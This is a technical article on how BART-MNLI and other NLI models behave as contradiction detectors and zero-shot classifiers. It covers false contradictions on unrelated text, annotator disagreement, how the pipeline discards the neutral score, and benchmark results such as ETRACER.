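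The MultiNLI row matters most here because BART-MNLI learned from the same pairs. The model found 62 of the 66 contradictions, a recall of 93.9%. Its precision was 10.9%, so it must have flagged about 568 pairs as contradictions (62 / 0.109), and about 506 of them were not. Nearly all of the 506 were neutral, so the model labelled about 56% of the neutral pairs as contradictions. It made only 19 false entailment predictions, so when it wrongly connected two texts, it nearly always labelled them a contradiction.

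The 56% does not estimate the rate for ordinary text, because RefNLI contains only pairs that RoBERTa had already labelled entailment or contradiction. Unrelated pairs that RoBERTa correctly labelled neutral were left out. A T5 model trained on similar data probably makes many of the same mistakes, so its false alarm rate should be lower on randomly chosen unrelated pairs. The recall may be too high, because any contradictions that RoBERTa mistook for neutral pairs are also missing. Precision also depends on how common contradictions are, and here they are 6.5% of the scored pairs. The test does show that a model that has learned its training task well can label hundreds of unrelated pairs as contradictions.

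The MultiNLI model's AUROC of 0.88 is more encouraging. Many of its false contradictions must score lower than the real ones, so a strict threshold would remove some of them. This would help less with a model trained only on SNLI, which has an AUROC of 0.72.

Chen and colleagues consider ANLI the most useful of the five datasets for detecting contradictions. They note that it arguably enforces reference determinacy the least, but that the datasets differ in too many other ways to draw a firm conclusion. The results for mixtures are less clear, since leaving out ANLI lowered the AUROC from 0.91 to 0.88 but raised precision from 15.8% to 19.9%. Leaving out MultiNLI removed about a third of the false contradictions. With only 66 real contradictions, the 95% confidence intervals for precision extend about four percentage points either way, so small differences in precision mean little.

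Gemini produced far fewer false contradictions than any of the T5 models, but it missed 27 of the 66 real ones. The figure of more than 80% false contradictions in the paper's abstract is the share of contradiction verdicts that were wrong, not the share of unrelated pairs that a model flagged. For Gemini, 63% of contradiction verdicts were wrong.

### Removing pairs with little word overlap

If the assumption in the training data causes these errors, removing the pairs that depend on it should reduce them. Checking over a million pairs by hand would be impractical, so Chen and colleagues used word overlap as a rough guide. They calculated the Jaccard similarity of each pair, which is the number of distinct words that occur in both texts divided by the number that occur in either:

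$$J = \frac{|P \cap H|}{|P \cup H|}$$

They discarded every contradiction and entailment pair with a similarity of 0.15 or less, then resampled the neutral pairs to keep the labels balanced. The filter removes the race car pair, which shares only "a" out of 17 distinct words, for a similarity of 0.06. The pair about two dogs in a field and pets on a couch depends on the assumption just as much, but the filter keeps it because its sentences share "are" and "a" out of 12 distinct words, for a similarity of 0.17.

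On the mixture of all five datasets, filtering reduced the number of false contradictions from about 326 to 220 and the number of real ones found from 61 to 56. Precision rose from 15.8% to 20.3%, and the share of neutral pairs labelled correctly rose from 54% to 69%. (The paper's figures for entailment in this comparison conflict with its main results, so it is unclear how much that label gained.)

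The AUROC for contradiction hardly changed, from 0.909 to 0.912. This suggests that filtering mainly made the model less likely to predict contradiction, without making it much better at telling real contradictions from other pairs. Raising the threshold might have had a similar effect. The filter may also teach the model a new shortcut, because the only remaining training pairs with very little overlap are neutral. A model that learns this could miss a conflict between "The inquiry found no fault with the minister" and a report that uses completely different words to accuse him of lying. Still, a crude filter removed a third of the false contradictions without new data, which supports the view that the training pairs are partly responsible.

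### Why annotators disagree

The race car pair's label is wrong for most practical purposes, even though its annotators were unanimous. On other pairs, people given the same instructions choose different labels, and collecting more votes does not resolve the disagreement.

For *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had 50 people rate each of 500 pairs from five datasets on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. Removing unreliable raters left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. If disagreement came only from carelessness, the ratings for each pair should scatter around a single value. They did for most pairs, but 20% had a substantial second cluster. Allowing for more than one cluster also tended to help predict held-out ratings, so the clusters were not just chance patterns. For one SNLI pair, people seemed to disagree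 about whether the two descriptions could refer to the same scenario.

More context may not resolve such cases. In a smaller experiment by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, people's ratings varied more when they were given more context. The variance was 0.34 for two single words, 0.41 for two sentences containing them, and 0.56 for a sentence with a full paragraph as its premise. Longer texts take more effort to judge, which may explain part of the increase, and the researchers call the result exploratory.

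A different approach removes the ambiguity from the sentences themselves. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, collected 1,645 pairs, about a third of them ambiguous, and had linguists write an unambiguous version for each reading. Given the premise "John and Anna are married" and the hypothesis "John and Anna are not a couple", five of nine crowdworkers chose neutral and four chose contradiction. When the premise said that they were married to each other, all nine chose contradiction. When it said that both were married, seven chose neutral and none chose contradiction. Across the ambiguous pairs, Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement, rose from 0.12 to 0.67 after the rewriting. Much of the disagreement therefore came from people interpreting the same sentences differently.

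Classifiers are much worse than people at recognising that a pair has several readings. Liu and colleagues tested models that could give a pair more than one label, and the best model predicted the exact set of labels for 43.6% of the pairs. The majority vote of crowdworkers, who saw the possible readings written out, was right 89.7% of the time. *Trick or Neat* (2025) tested reworded versions of ambiguous sentences and found that most language models still had trouble identifying ambiguity.

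It is less clear how much disagreement is due to reference. In Liu and colleagues' sample, only 2.9% of the ambiguous pairs are ambiguous because of what an expression refers to. Chen and colleagues found ambiguous references in nearly half of 1,000 SNLI and MultiNLI pairs that other researchers had chosen for low agreement. Annotators were more likely to choose neutral for these pairs, as one would expect if some annotators were unwilling to assume that both sentences describe the same event.

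They also argue that ambiguous references increase disagreement over whether a pair is a contradiction or neutral, but their evidence for this is weak. They measure agreement by the correlation between the numbers of votes for the two labels across pairs, and treat −1 as perfect agreement. But if nobody votes for entailment, the other two counts always add up to 100, so their correlation is −1 even if voters split almost evenly on most pairs. The SNLI figures also contradict their claim, since the correlation is −0.61 with ambiguous references and −0.23 without, which by their measure means more agreement when references are ambiguous.

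Negation and quantifiers explain little of the disagreement. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, used a program to tag words such as "not", "every" and "most" in 3,113 low-agreement pairs. These features accounted for only a few percent of the variation in how much people disagreed. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) sorts the causes into uncertainty about what a sentence means, gaps in the guidelines, and the behaviour of annotators. Better guidelines could fill these gaps, for example by specifying whether to assume that both sentences describe the same event, but they would not make an ambiguous sentence clear.

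### What an accuracy score measures

A pair of texts has a single correct label only if it is settled what the texts refer to, which reading of the words applies, and how unlikely a combination has to be to count as a contradiction. Most test sets are built as if every pair had such a label, with the majority vote of five people as the answer. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, tested how stable those answers are. For their dataset, ChaosNLI, they collected 100 new labels for each of the 3,113 development pairs in SNLI and matched MultiNLI on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed.

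The new majority differed from the old one for 25% of these SNLI pairs and 32% of these MultiNLI pairs. In one pair, the caption describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original vote was three to two for entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. The changed labels make up 3.8% of the whole SNLI development set and 5.1% of the MultiNLI one. A model that always gave the most common human answer would therefore be marked wrong on about one MultiNLI pair in twenty, and possibly more, since nobody relabelled the other pairs. Large BART gets about one in ten wrong, so a difference of one or two percentage points between models of similar accuracy is hard to interpret.

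Models were right on about 90% of the ChaosNLI pairs with the highest agreement and about 50% of those with the lowest. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, examined 40 MultiNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B had supposedly got wrong, and found some ambiguity or room for interpretation in all of them. But the remaining errors are not all matters of opinion, because most of the MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI have a majority answer that models could learn to predict. When a second group of 100 people labelled a sample of these pairs, their majority label matched the first group's 86% of the time, compared with 64% for the best model and 59% for BART.

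A contradiction probability of 0.6 also does not mean that 60% of readers would see a contradiction. Nie and colleagues compared the probabilities models gave each label with the share of people who chose it, using a distance that runs from 0 (identical) to 1. On the MultiNLI pairs, BART's average distance was 0.32, slightly worse than the 0.30 obtained by giving each label a probability of one third. The distance between two groups of 100 people was only 0.07. Madaan and colleagues found that newer and larger models came closer to the human votes, but a second group of people was still closer.

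These problems concern pairs that people find difficult, whereas unrelated texts are usually easy for people. Accuracy on SNLI or MultiNLI is almost no guide to how a model handles unrelated texts, because the test pairs rest on the same assumption as the training pairs. For example, a model is marked wrong if it labels the race car and the lonely road neutral.

One remedy is to add a label for pairs that conflict only if they refer to the same thing, as RefNLI does. *Semantic Commit* (2025), which describes a tool for finding conflicts in the instructions people give to AI systems, similarly separates direct conflicts from ambiguous ones, which further context could reconcile. BART-MNLI has no such label, so a user has to check by other means that two texts are about the same thing before relying on its contradiction score.

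## How zero-shot classification uses the contradiction score

Many people first use BART-MNLI for zero-shot classification, which means sorting texts into classes that the model never saw in training. A newspaper could use it to separate sport articles from politics articles without labelling any of them first. Here, the contradiction output helps decide whether a class fits a text, not whether two documents conflict. The usual software discards the neutral output.

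### From class names to hypotheses

Yin, Hay and Roth proposed the method in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (2019). A person can decide whether a text is about sport by asking whether "this text is about sport" is true of it, and the method has an inference model do the same. The text is the premise, and a template turns each class name into a hypothesis. The templates began "this text is about" for topics, "this text expresses" for emotions and "the people there need" for reports of emergencies. Adding a class takes only another hypothesis, with no new training.

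One zero-shot classifier is a BERT model trained on inference data with the neutral and contradiction labels merged into "non-entailment", so it has no contradiction output. Trained on MultiNLI and given only class names, it assigned 43.4% of Yahoo Answers questions to the correct one of ten topics; guessing would give 10%. Replacing the names with dictionary definitions lowered this to 17.2%. The definition of sport as "an active diversion requiring physical exertion and competition" means much the same as the word, but it probably shares fewer words with a question about football. On emergencies, the model's weighted F1 was about 15%, slightly above the 11% from always choosing the most common class.

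### From logits to class scores

Hugging Face implements the method in its zero-shot classification pipeline. The default template is "This example is" followed by the class name. The pipeline runs the model once for each class, producing three logits per class, and can convert these into scores in two ways.

If only one class can be right, the pipeline applies a softmax to the entailment logits of all the classes. With $K$ classes and $z_e^{(k)}$ as the entailment logit for class $k$, the score is

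$$s_k = \frac{e^{z_e^{(k)}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_e^{(j)}}}$$

This formula uses neither the neutral nor the contradiction logit. The scores add up to 1 even if no class fits the text. In the example on BART-MNLI's model card, the sentence "one day I will see the world" scores 0.994 for travel and about 0.003 each for dancing and cooking. Removing a class leaves the ratios between the others unchanged, so if dancing and cooking were the only classes, dancing would score 0.53.

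The formula also compares entailment logits across hypotheses, though training doesn't make them comparable. Training depends only on the differences between the three logits for each premise-hypothesis pair, so one hypothesis could have a higher entailment logit than another because all three of its logits are higher.

If several classes can be right at once, the pipeline scores each class separately, with a softmax over its entailment and contradiction logits:

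$$s_k = \frac{e^{z_e^{(k)}}}{e^{z_e^{(k)}} + e^{z_c^{(k)}}} = \frac{p_e^{(k)}}{p_e^{(k)} + p_c^{(k)}}$$

The second form uses the ordinary three-way probabilities and gives the same result, because their shared denominator cancels. This formula also applies when a user supplies a single class name, as seen in the code of Informers, a Ruby version of the pipeline. The first formula would always give a single class a score of 1.

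When classes are scored independently, a label gets a low score only if contradiction outweighs entailment. On the model card, the label "dancing" scores 0.006 in this mode, so BART-MNLI assigned contradiction about 170 times the probability of entailment. A wish to see the world does not strictly contradict the statement that the text is about dancing, but the label should still score low. The tendency to treat unrelated texts as contradictions, which causes false alarms between documents, is therefore useful for classification.

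### When neutral has most of the probability

Suppose the text is "The council will meet again on Thursday" and the class is "budget cuts". The council might discuss cuts or something else, so a good model should choose neutral. Say it gives neutral 96%, entailment 3% and contradiction 1%. The pipeline discards the neutral probability and divides entailment by the sum of entailment and contradiction, so the score is 0.03 / 0.04 = 0.75. If entailment were 1% and contradiction 3%, the score would be 0.25.

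| Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Score if neutral counts against the class | Score if neutral is discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The fourth column follows Yin and colleagues, who merged neutral with contradiction, and the last follows the pipeline. In the last column, an output with nearly all its probability on neutral gets the same score as one with a fairly high probability of entailment, so a user who sees only the 0.75 cannot tell them apart.

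A score of 0.9 only requires entailment to be nine times as likely as contradiction, so 3.6% for entailment and 0.4% for contradiction are enough. This may be one reason why a user complained that many classes scored above 0.9 when the pipeline scored them independently, in the Hugging Face forum thread *New pipeline for zero-shot text classification*. The reply recommended the single-choice mode where possible, because picking the best of several classes is easier than judging each one alone. Otherwise, it suggested testing examples to find a threshold that works. However, a threshold on this score cannot recover the neutral probability, so recognising "neither" requires all three outputs.

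### Scientific claims without evidence

A recent study of fact-checking shows how much discarding neutral can matter when both texts are real. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026) tested whether models could tell if a source text supports a scientific claim, contradicts it or does not provide enough evidence. They used 2,035 claims from SciFact, which pairs claims with the abstracts of research papers, and CliniFact, which covers clinical research.

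| Correct label | SciFact | CliniFact |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 296 | 562 |
| Contradict | 152 | 0 |
| Not enough evidence | 0 | 1,025 |

For each claim, a search step picked the five most relevant sentences from the source. A DeBERTa model trained on MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI then took each sentence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. The researchers added up the five entailment probabilities, weighted by relevance, did the same for contradiction, and divided each total by the sum of the two. The verdict was "Support" if entailment's share was at least 0.52 and "Contradict" if contradiction's share was. They left out the neutral probabilities so that four irrelevant sentences could not outweigh one decisive sentence.

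The two shares always add up to 1, so the system could answer "Not Enough Evidence" only when entailment's share fell between 0.48 and 0.52. It did so for 47 of the 1,025 claims that lacked evidence, a recall of 0.05. It labelled 447 of the others "Support" and 531 "Contradict". It also labelled 166 claims that the source supports "Contradict", which brought the total to 697 CliniFact claims, none of which has that label in the dataset. Across both datasets, it found 89% of the real contradictions, but only 15% of its "Contradict" verdicts were right.

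For 61.5% of the 978 misclassified claims, the model gave neutral, the label for missing evidence, more than 90% of the weighted probability. In one case, neutral had 97% and entailment's share of the rest was 0.551 (about 1.65%, against 1.35% for contradiction), so the system answered "Support". If it had answered "Not Enough Evidence" whenever neutral was above 90%, it would have got about 600 more of these claims right, raising recall for that label from 5% to about 63%. But it would also have misclassified some supported claims, including one where neutral had 96% and entailment's share of the rest was 0.517.

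The researchers chose the formula in a way that made this failure hard to notice. They compared it with two alternatives on SciFact claims that were all either supported or contradicted, and counted every "Not Enough Evidence" answer as an error. One alternative took the highest entailment and contradiction probabilities among the five sentences and gave a verdict only if the larger one passed a threshold. Both probabilities were low when the neutral probability was high, so this method could answer "Not Enough Evidence", but doing so never raised its score on the tuning data.

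On SciFact, the DeBERTa system was 74.3% accurate, close to the 70% to 78% of three language models with seven or eight billion parameters. On CliniFact, it was 27.0% accurate, while the language models were 79% to 84% accurate. The results are close on SciFact because "not enough evidence" is never the right answer in that test, and the DeBERTa system rarely gives it. The language models gave it more often, and on SciFact they were wrong each time. The two datasets also differ in subject and style, so discarding neutral may not explain the whole difference.

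Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues tried to reduce errors by combining the two kinds of model. They kept a verdict only if both models agreed, and answered "Not Enough Evidence" otherwise. For Qwen3 8B, the best of the language models, this corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overturned 133 correct ones. Its macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the three labels, fell from 0.79 to 0.74.

### Passing "contradiction" as a class name

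If a user joins two documents into one text and gives the pipeline the class names "contradiction" and "agreement", the pipeline uses the whole text as the premise. For the text "The museum opened in 1952. The museum opened in 1961.", the hypothesis for the first class is "This example is contradiction." The model judges whether that hypothesis follows from the two sentences together. It never receives one sentence as a claim to check against the other.

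The model's input includes both museum sentences, so the model might still pick up some sign of the conflict. But the labels in MultiNLI describe how a hypothesis relates to its premise, so training did not reward detecting conflicts within a premise. A report of a political quarrel could score higher for "contradiction" than the two museum sentences do, because its subject is disagreement. In the single-choice mode, the score does not use the model's contradiction logit, even though the class is named "contradiction".

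To compare the two sentences, a program has to give the model one as the premise and the other as the hypothesis, then read the contradiction probability directly. The pipeline forms this pair if the user passes the second sentence as the only class name, with a template that adds no words. But it still discards the neutral score, so two unrelated sentences could get a score that strongly suggests entailment or contradiction.

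### Variation between tasks and training runs

There is only weak evidence that good results in zero-shot classification are a reason to trust a model's understanding of sentence pairs. In *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification*, Ma, Yao and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on MultiNLI five times, with different random seeds and settings, and tested each version on six classification datasets. They also tested a BERT with no inference training. BERT's original training included predicting whether one passage follows another, so they used that prediction to decide whether a class sentence went with a text. The table gives weighted F1 for emotions and emergencies, and accuracy for the other datasets.

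| Dataset | Always the commonest class | Trained on MultiNLI, lowest to highest of five runs | No inference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo topics | 10.0% | 26.9–50.2% | 53.1% |
| News topics | 25.0% | 50.0–77.7% | 78.3% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 50.9% | 66.1–70.9% | 79.7% |
| Requests to a voice assistant | 17.7% | 68.4–77.6% | 81.3% |
| Emotions | 5.9% | 15.7–20.5% | 16.1% |
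| Emergencies | 11.0% | 14.5–18.7% | 19.9% |

The five versions scored between 90.0% and 90.8% on MultiNLI with neutral and contradiction merged, but their scores on Yahoo topics differed by as much as 23 points. The BERT without inference training beat all five on every dataset except emotions. The last column shows its scores with the class sentence before the text, which was the better order on four of the six datasets. With the text first, it still beat every MultiNLI version on Yahoo topics, film reviews and emergencies.

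Topic classification also seems to depend little on sentence structure. When Ma and colleagues shuffled the words of each input, the accuracy of a MultiNLI model rose by 1.6 points on Yahoo topics and 2.7 on news, and fell by 6.4 on film reviews. A model can therefore sort texts by topic without using information about who did what to whom, which contradiction detection requires. Ma and colleagues also tried three training methods that reduce reliance on word overlap, which raised accuracy on HANS from 53% to between 65% and 67% but did not improve classification overall.

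Zero-shot classification sometimes fails because the model's inference is correct. One user asked a voice assistant to "make me a reservation in tn somewhere nearby for a party of 4". The correct class was booking a restaurant, but the MultiNLI model gave the hypothesis "i want to book a restaurant" an entailment probability of 0.012. Replacing "restaurant" with "place" raised the probability to 0.918. Strictly, the model was right, since the user hadn't mentioned food.

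The choice of template also affects accuracy. On film reviews, the pair "The movie is great" and "The movie is terrible" gave 67.5% accuracy, while "The movie is good" and "The movie is bad" gave 75.8%. "The person feels good" and "The person feels bad" fit film reviews less well but gave 78.3%.

### Whether skill at inference carries over

A larger benchmark, *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026), is more favourable to inference training. It compared 38 models on 22 English datasets covering topics, sentiment, the intent behind a request, and emotion. The table gives macro-F1 for BART-MNLI and the best model of each main type. An embedding model turns the text and each class description into separate lists of numbers and compares them. A reranker, a type of model used in search, reads both together and scores how relevant one is to the other.

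| Model | Topic | Sentiment | Intent | Emotion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-MNLI | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, trained on five inference datasets | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| GTE-large (embedding model) | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Mistral Nemo, 12 billion parameters (language model) | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

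Large BERT without inference training averaged only 0.30 in Aarab's tests, but this is compatible with Ma and colleagues' results because the two studies used such models differently. Aarab compared separate representations of the text and the class, whereas Ma and colleagues used BERT's prediction of whether one passage follows another. BERT's original training can prepare it to match texts with classes, but only if the classifier uses the part of the model trained on pairs of passages.

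Aarab found an almost linear relationship between NLI classifiers' skill at inference and their skill at classification. Aarab measured inference skill by AUROC for separating entailed pairs from all others, so a model could score well while confusing neutral with contradiction. The classification method doesn't use the contradiction score either, because it picks the class with the highest entailment logit. Some of the models were trained with only two labels, entailment and everything else, and they did about as well as those trained with all three. DeBERTa-v3-large averaged 0.59 with two labels and 0.60 with three. A good score on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a model can recognise contradictions, since a model without a contradiction output can also score well.

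A model that does better on MultiNLI can do worse at zero-shot classification. Fahs, Berjawi and Khatoun (2026), in *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection*, tested four MultiNLI-trained models on US news sentences that experts had labelled as biased or not. They used the pipeline with its default template and the class names "biased" and "not biased". BART-MNLI got a macro-F1 of 0.49 and DeBERTa-v3-large 0.50, about what guessing would give. RoBERTa-large got 0.63, although DeBERTa-v3-large does better on MultiNLI. A smaller RoBERTa that they trained on labelled examples reached 0.85.

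Fahs and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that bias often lies in word choice and doesn't change what a sentence asserts. If so, even a heavily slanted sentence would not entail "This example is biased". The same applies to "This example is contradiction", which describes a text but is not something the text asserts. The negation in "not biased" may also cause errors, because these models have learned to associate negation in a hypothesis with contradiction. On a second set of news articles, BART-MNLI's macro-F1 was 0.24, which suggests that it put most sentences in one class.

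These results are compatible with Aarab's. A trend across 22 datasets is weak evidence about any one task, and Fahs and colleagues tested only four models with one template. Ma and colleagues' five runs also show that models with nearly equal inference scores can differ widely in classification. Inference skill probably helps separate weak models from strong ones, but is a poor guide to choosing among strong ones for a particular task.

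BART-MNLI also did poorly on Reddit comments about false claims. For *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Lin and colleagues (2026) labelled 900 comments on three claims, with equal numbers that spread the claim, corrected it or did neither. They call BART-MNLI a strong zero-shot baseline because it needs little compute and, in their view, is balanced across the classes. It took 0.05 seconds per comment, compared with 42 seconds for the largest language model they ran themselves. But with general class names, its macro-F1 was 0.33, the lowest of the nine models and what random guessing would give with three equally common classes. Its F1 on corrections was 0.17. The best language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a macro-F1 of 0.50, and a RoBERTa fine-tuned on a few hundred comments per topic had 0.62.

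The wording of the hypotheses may explain part of this. One hypothesis combined the template "This text is about" with the class name "spreads misinformation", which is ungrammatical. Class names written for each topic, such as "outrage" and "fact-check", raised BART-MNLI's score from 0.31 to 0.54 on a claim about who owns California's water, but made almost no difference on the other two claims. Lee and colleagues chose these names after looking at the labelled comments, so 0.54 is probably higher than a new user could expect.

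BART-MNLI received each comment without the claim the comment was responding to, which was that one billionaire couple owns almost all the water in California. A contradiction detector would take the comment as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. A comment that corrected the claim should then get a high contradiction probability, and an off-topic comment should be classified as neutral.

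## How BART-MNLI performs when asked to find contradictions

BART-MNLI labels about nine in ten MultiNLI pairs correctly, as Lewis and colleagues reported and Arakelyan and colleagues confirmed with the public checkpoint. That figure combines all three labels. Chen and colleagues report that BERT-large, an older model trained on the same pairs, has an F1 of 0.89 for entailment, 0.88 for neutral and 0.83 for contradiction, so BART-MNLI may also be weaker on contradictions than it is overall.

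Some of this skill carries over to other datasets. Arakelyan and colleagues found that the model scored 87.6% on SNLI but less than 50% on ANLI's adversarial pairs. Pairs of sentences taken from separate documents differ from all of these test pairs because neither sentence was written to go with the other and few of the pairs conflict.

### A test on answers and their sources

*ETRACER* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes the most detailed test of the unmodified checkpoint as a contradiction detector. The test uses 700 human-written answers to questions about medicine, finance, technology and four other subjects, along with the documents each answer cites. Two annotators compared each sentence of an answer with every sentence of its sources and marked the source sentences that supported or contradicted it. A third annotator settled the 7.3% of cases where the first two disagreed.

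The annotators found 4,565 supporting pairs but only 94 contradicting ones, too few to train or test a model on. Chu and colleagues therefore had people write short paragraphs that contradict particular answer sentences and added each paragraph to the sources as a new document, which produced 3,246 more contradicting pairs. Another person checked each paragraph. Different people wrote the paragraphs for the training, development and test sets, so that a model could not score well by learning one writer's style.

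The table shows how well several models found contradictions in the test set. The counts are calculated from the reported precision and recall, which are consistent with a total of 625 contradictions.

| Model | Found (of 625) | False contradictions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-MNLI | 427 | 628 | 40.5% | 68.3% | 50.8 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, trained on several inference datasets | 437 | 401 | 52.1% | 69.9% | 59.7 |
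| GPT-4o, no examples in the prompt | 304 | 30 | 91.0% | 48.6% | 63.4 |
| GPT-4o, seven examples | 406 | 59 | 87.3% | 65.0% | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, no examples | 439 | 36 | 92.4% | 70.2% | 79.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, seven examples | 512 | 60 | 89.5% | 81.9% | 85.5 |

BART-MNLI found more of the contradictions than GPT-4o did with either prompt, but its precision was low. Qwen3 with no examples found 12 more contradictions than BART-MNLI and raised only 36 false alarms, compared with BART-MNLI's 628. The comparison slightly favours the language models, which received the whole answer and all its sources at once, while BART-MNLI received one pair of sentences at a time. DeBERTa also received one pair at a time, but it raised about a third fewer false alarms than BART-MNLI. Sulc (2025), in *A Straightforward Pipeline for Targeted Entailment and Contradiction Detection*, describes BART-MNLI as highly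 accurate but chose the same DeBERTa checkpoint after trying several models. Sulc tested the finished system on only three short texts, so this choice is weak evidence for DeBERTa.

Chu and colleagues also divided the constructed contradictions into explicit and implicit ones. Explicit contradictions change the wording directly, with a negation, an opposite or a different number. Implicit ones take a step of reasoning to detect, as when an answer claims that a drug reduces mortality and the source reports no survival benefit over a placebo. BART-MNLI's F1 was 57.4 on explicit contradictions and 45.2 on implicit ones. DeBERTa scored 67.3 and 53.3, and Qwen3 with seven examples scored 91.3 and 81.5. GPT-4o with no examples scored 42.3 on implicit contradictions, slightly below BART-MNLI, though the confidence intervals overlap.

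The order of the sentences may have put BART-MNLI at a disadvantage. In the models they trained themselves, Chu and colleagues put the answer sentence before the source sentence. If they did the same for BART-MNLI, they were testing whether the answer entails the source, but checking support requires testing whether the source entails the answer. This could partly explain why BART-MNLI recognised only 34% of the supporting pairs. The order should matter less for contradictions, since contradiction is symmetric.

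### False alarms at a realistic frequency

The 40.5% precision depends on the added contradictions, which make conflicts much more common than in the original documents. Estimating precision without them requires the false alarm rate. The 140 test answers contain an average of 73.1 sentence pairs each, or about 10,200 in total. Roughly 9,600 of these pairs are not contradictions, and BART-MNLI flagged 628 of them, a false alarm rate of about 6.5%.

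The 94 naturally occurring contradictions make up about 0.2% of all pairs. At that rate, 10,000 pairs would contain 20 contradictions. With the same recall and false alarm rate, BART-MNLI would find about 14 of them and raise about 650 false alarms, so roughly one flag in 50 would be correct. The real share of correct flags could be somewhat higher, because some of the 628 false alarms may come from the constructed paragraphs. A sentence written to contradict one part of an answer also forms pairs with the other parts, and those pairs are easy to mistake for contradictions.

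### The 24 natural contradictions

The test set contains only 24 of the natural contradictions. BART-MNLI found 10 of them (42%), more than any other model Chu and colleagues used for comparison. DeBERTa and Qwen3 found eight each, and GPT-4o found seven when given no examples and five when given some.

This result favours BART-MNLI most, but it measures only recall. BART-MNLI flagged about 10% of all test pairs and GPT-4o without examples about 3%, and a model that flags more pairs will usually find more of the real conflicts. BART-MNLI still found 10 of the 24 real conflicts, far more than the two or three that random flagging at the same rate would find. Its lead over DeBERTa and Qwen3 is only two pairs, which could easily be chance.

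Chu and colleagues then trained BART on their own training set. It scored an F1 of 74.6 on the whole test set, compared with 50.8 for BART-MNLI, and produced fewer false contradictions (191). But it found none of the 24 natural contradictions. DeBERTa found eight of them before the same training and one afterwards. Chu and colleagues conclude that these models learned what the constructed contradictions look like but could not apply what they had learned to other contradictions.

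That explanation is plausible, since about 97% of the contradictions in the dataset are constructed. However, the comparison does not show that training erased an ability BART-MNLI already had. Chu and colleagues started from the original BART, so the model that found none had never been trained on MultiNLI's contradictions. They also weighted errors on irrelevant pairs ten times as heavily as other errors during training, which would make a model less likely to flag anything doubtful.

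The 24 pairs are enough to suggest a real difference between the two versions of BART. BART-MNLI does better on all ten pairs where they disagree. If each version were equally likely to do better on such a pair, a split this uneven would occur about once in 500 times. But this calculation wrongly treats the pairs as independent. The 94 natural contradictions involve only 48 answer sentences, because several source sentences often contradict the same one, so the 24 test pairs may represent only a dozen or so separate conflicts. With so few pairs, BART-MNLI's own rate is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 25% to 61%.

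A larger experiment with chatbots suggests, by contrast, that training on constructed contradictions can help models detect ones that nobody constructed. For *I like fish, especially dolphins* (2020), crowdworkers extended existing dialogues so that a speaker contradicts an earlier remark. The researchers trained models on these dialogues and tested them on 764 conversations between people and chatbots, half of which end with the chatbot contradicting itself. RoBERTa classified 73.2% of the conversations correctly when trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, and 84.7% when trained on the written contradictions. BART, trained on the same dialogues, was less accurate on the chatbot conversations (79.2%) than on new written dialogues (94.5%). When the researchers ran their detectors on all the chatbots' remarks, where contradictions were much rarer, the best precision was 23.9%.

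### Reading the surrounding sentences

Chu and colleagues' own model, eTracer, found 18 of the 24 natural contradictions and had an F1 of 89.2 on the whole test set. It reads the full answer and all its sources together, then gives a label to each pair of sentences. A version with the same underlying network and training objective that received only one pair at a time scored 70.0 and found one of the 24. (The paper states that eTracer's confidence interval on the natural contradictions lies above those of all the other models, but its lower end, 55%, is below the upper end of BART-MNLI's.)

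Context matters because half of the 24 conflicts cannot be recognised from a single source sentence. eTracer found 10 of those 12, and the version limited to single pairs found none. When Chu and colleagues shuffled the source sentences, eTracer's F1 fell to about 70, so it relies heavily on their order. Some of that reliance may be a shortcut, since each constructed paragraph is a separate document and its contradicting sentences are adjacent. But a version of eTracer trained without any natural contradictions also found 18 of the 24, which suggests that it learned more than the layout.

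Readers do not always act on a flagged contradiction, even when the flag is correct. Chu and colleagues asked 30 people to decide whether they would cite each sentence of an answer as it stood. When a source contradicted a sentence, participants rejected the sentence 27.9% of the time with only the documents, 23.4% with the supporting passages highlighted, and 51.9% with the contradicting passages highlighted too. The highlights came from human annotations, so they contained none of the false alarms that a detector like BART-MNLI would add.

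### Near-certain contradiction scores for unrelated text

In *Trustworthy RAG*, Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) describe encountering the false alarms while building a safety check for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers questions using documents found by a search. Their system uses BART-MNLI to compare each retrieved document with the answer. They observed that it gave contradiction probabilities of about 0.99 both to real contradictions and to unrelated text, so no threshold could separate the two. A model might do this if its training pairs always described the same event.

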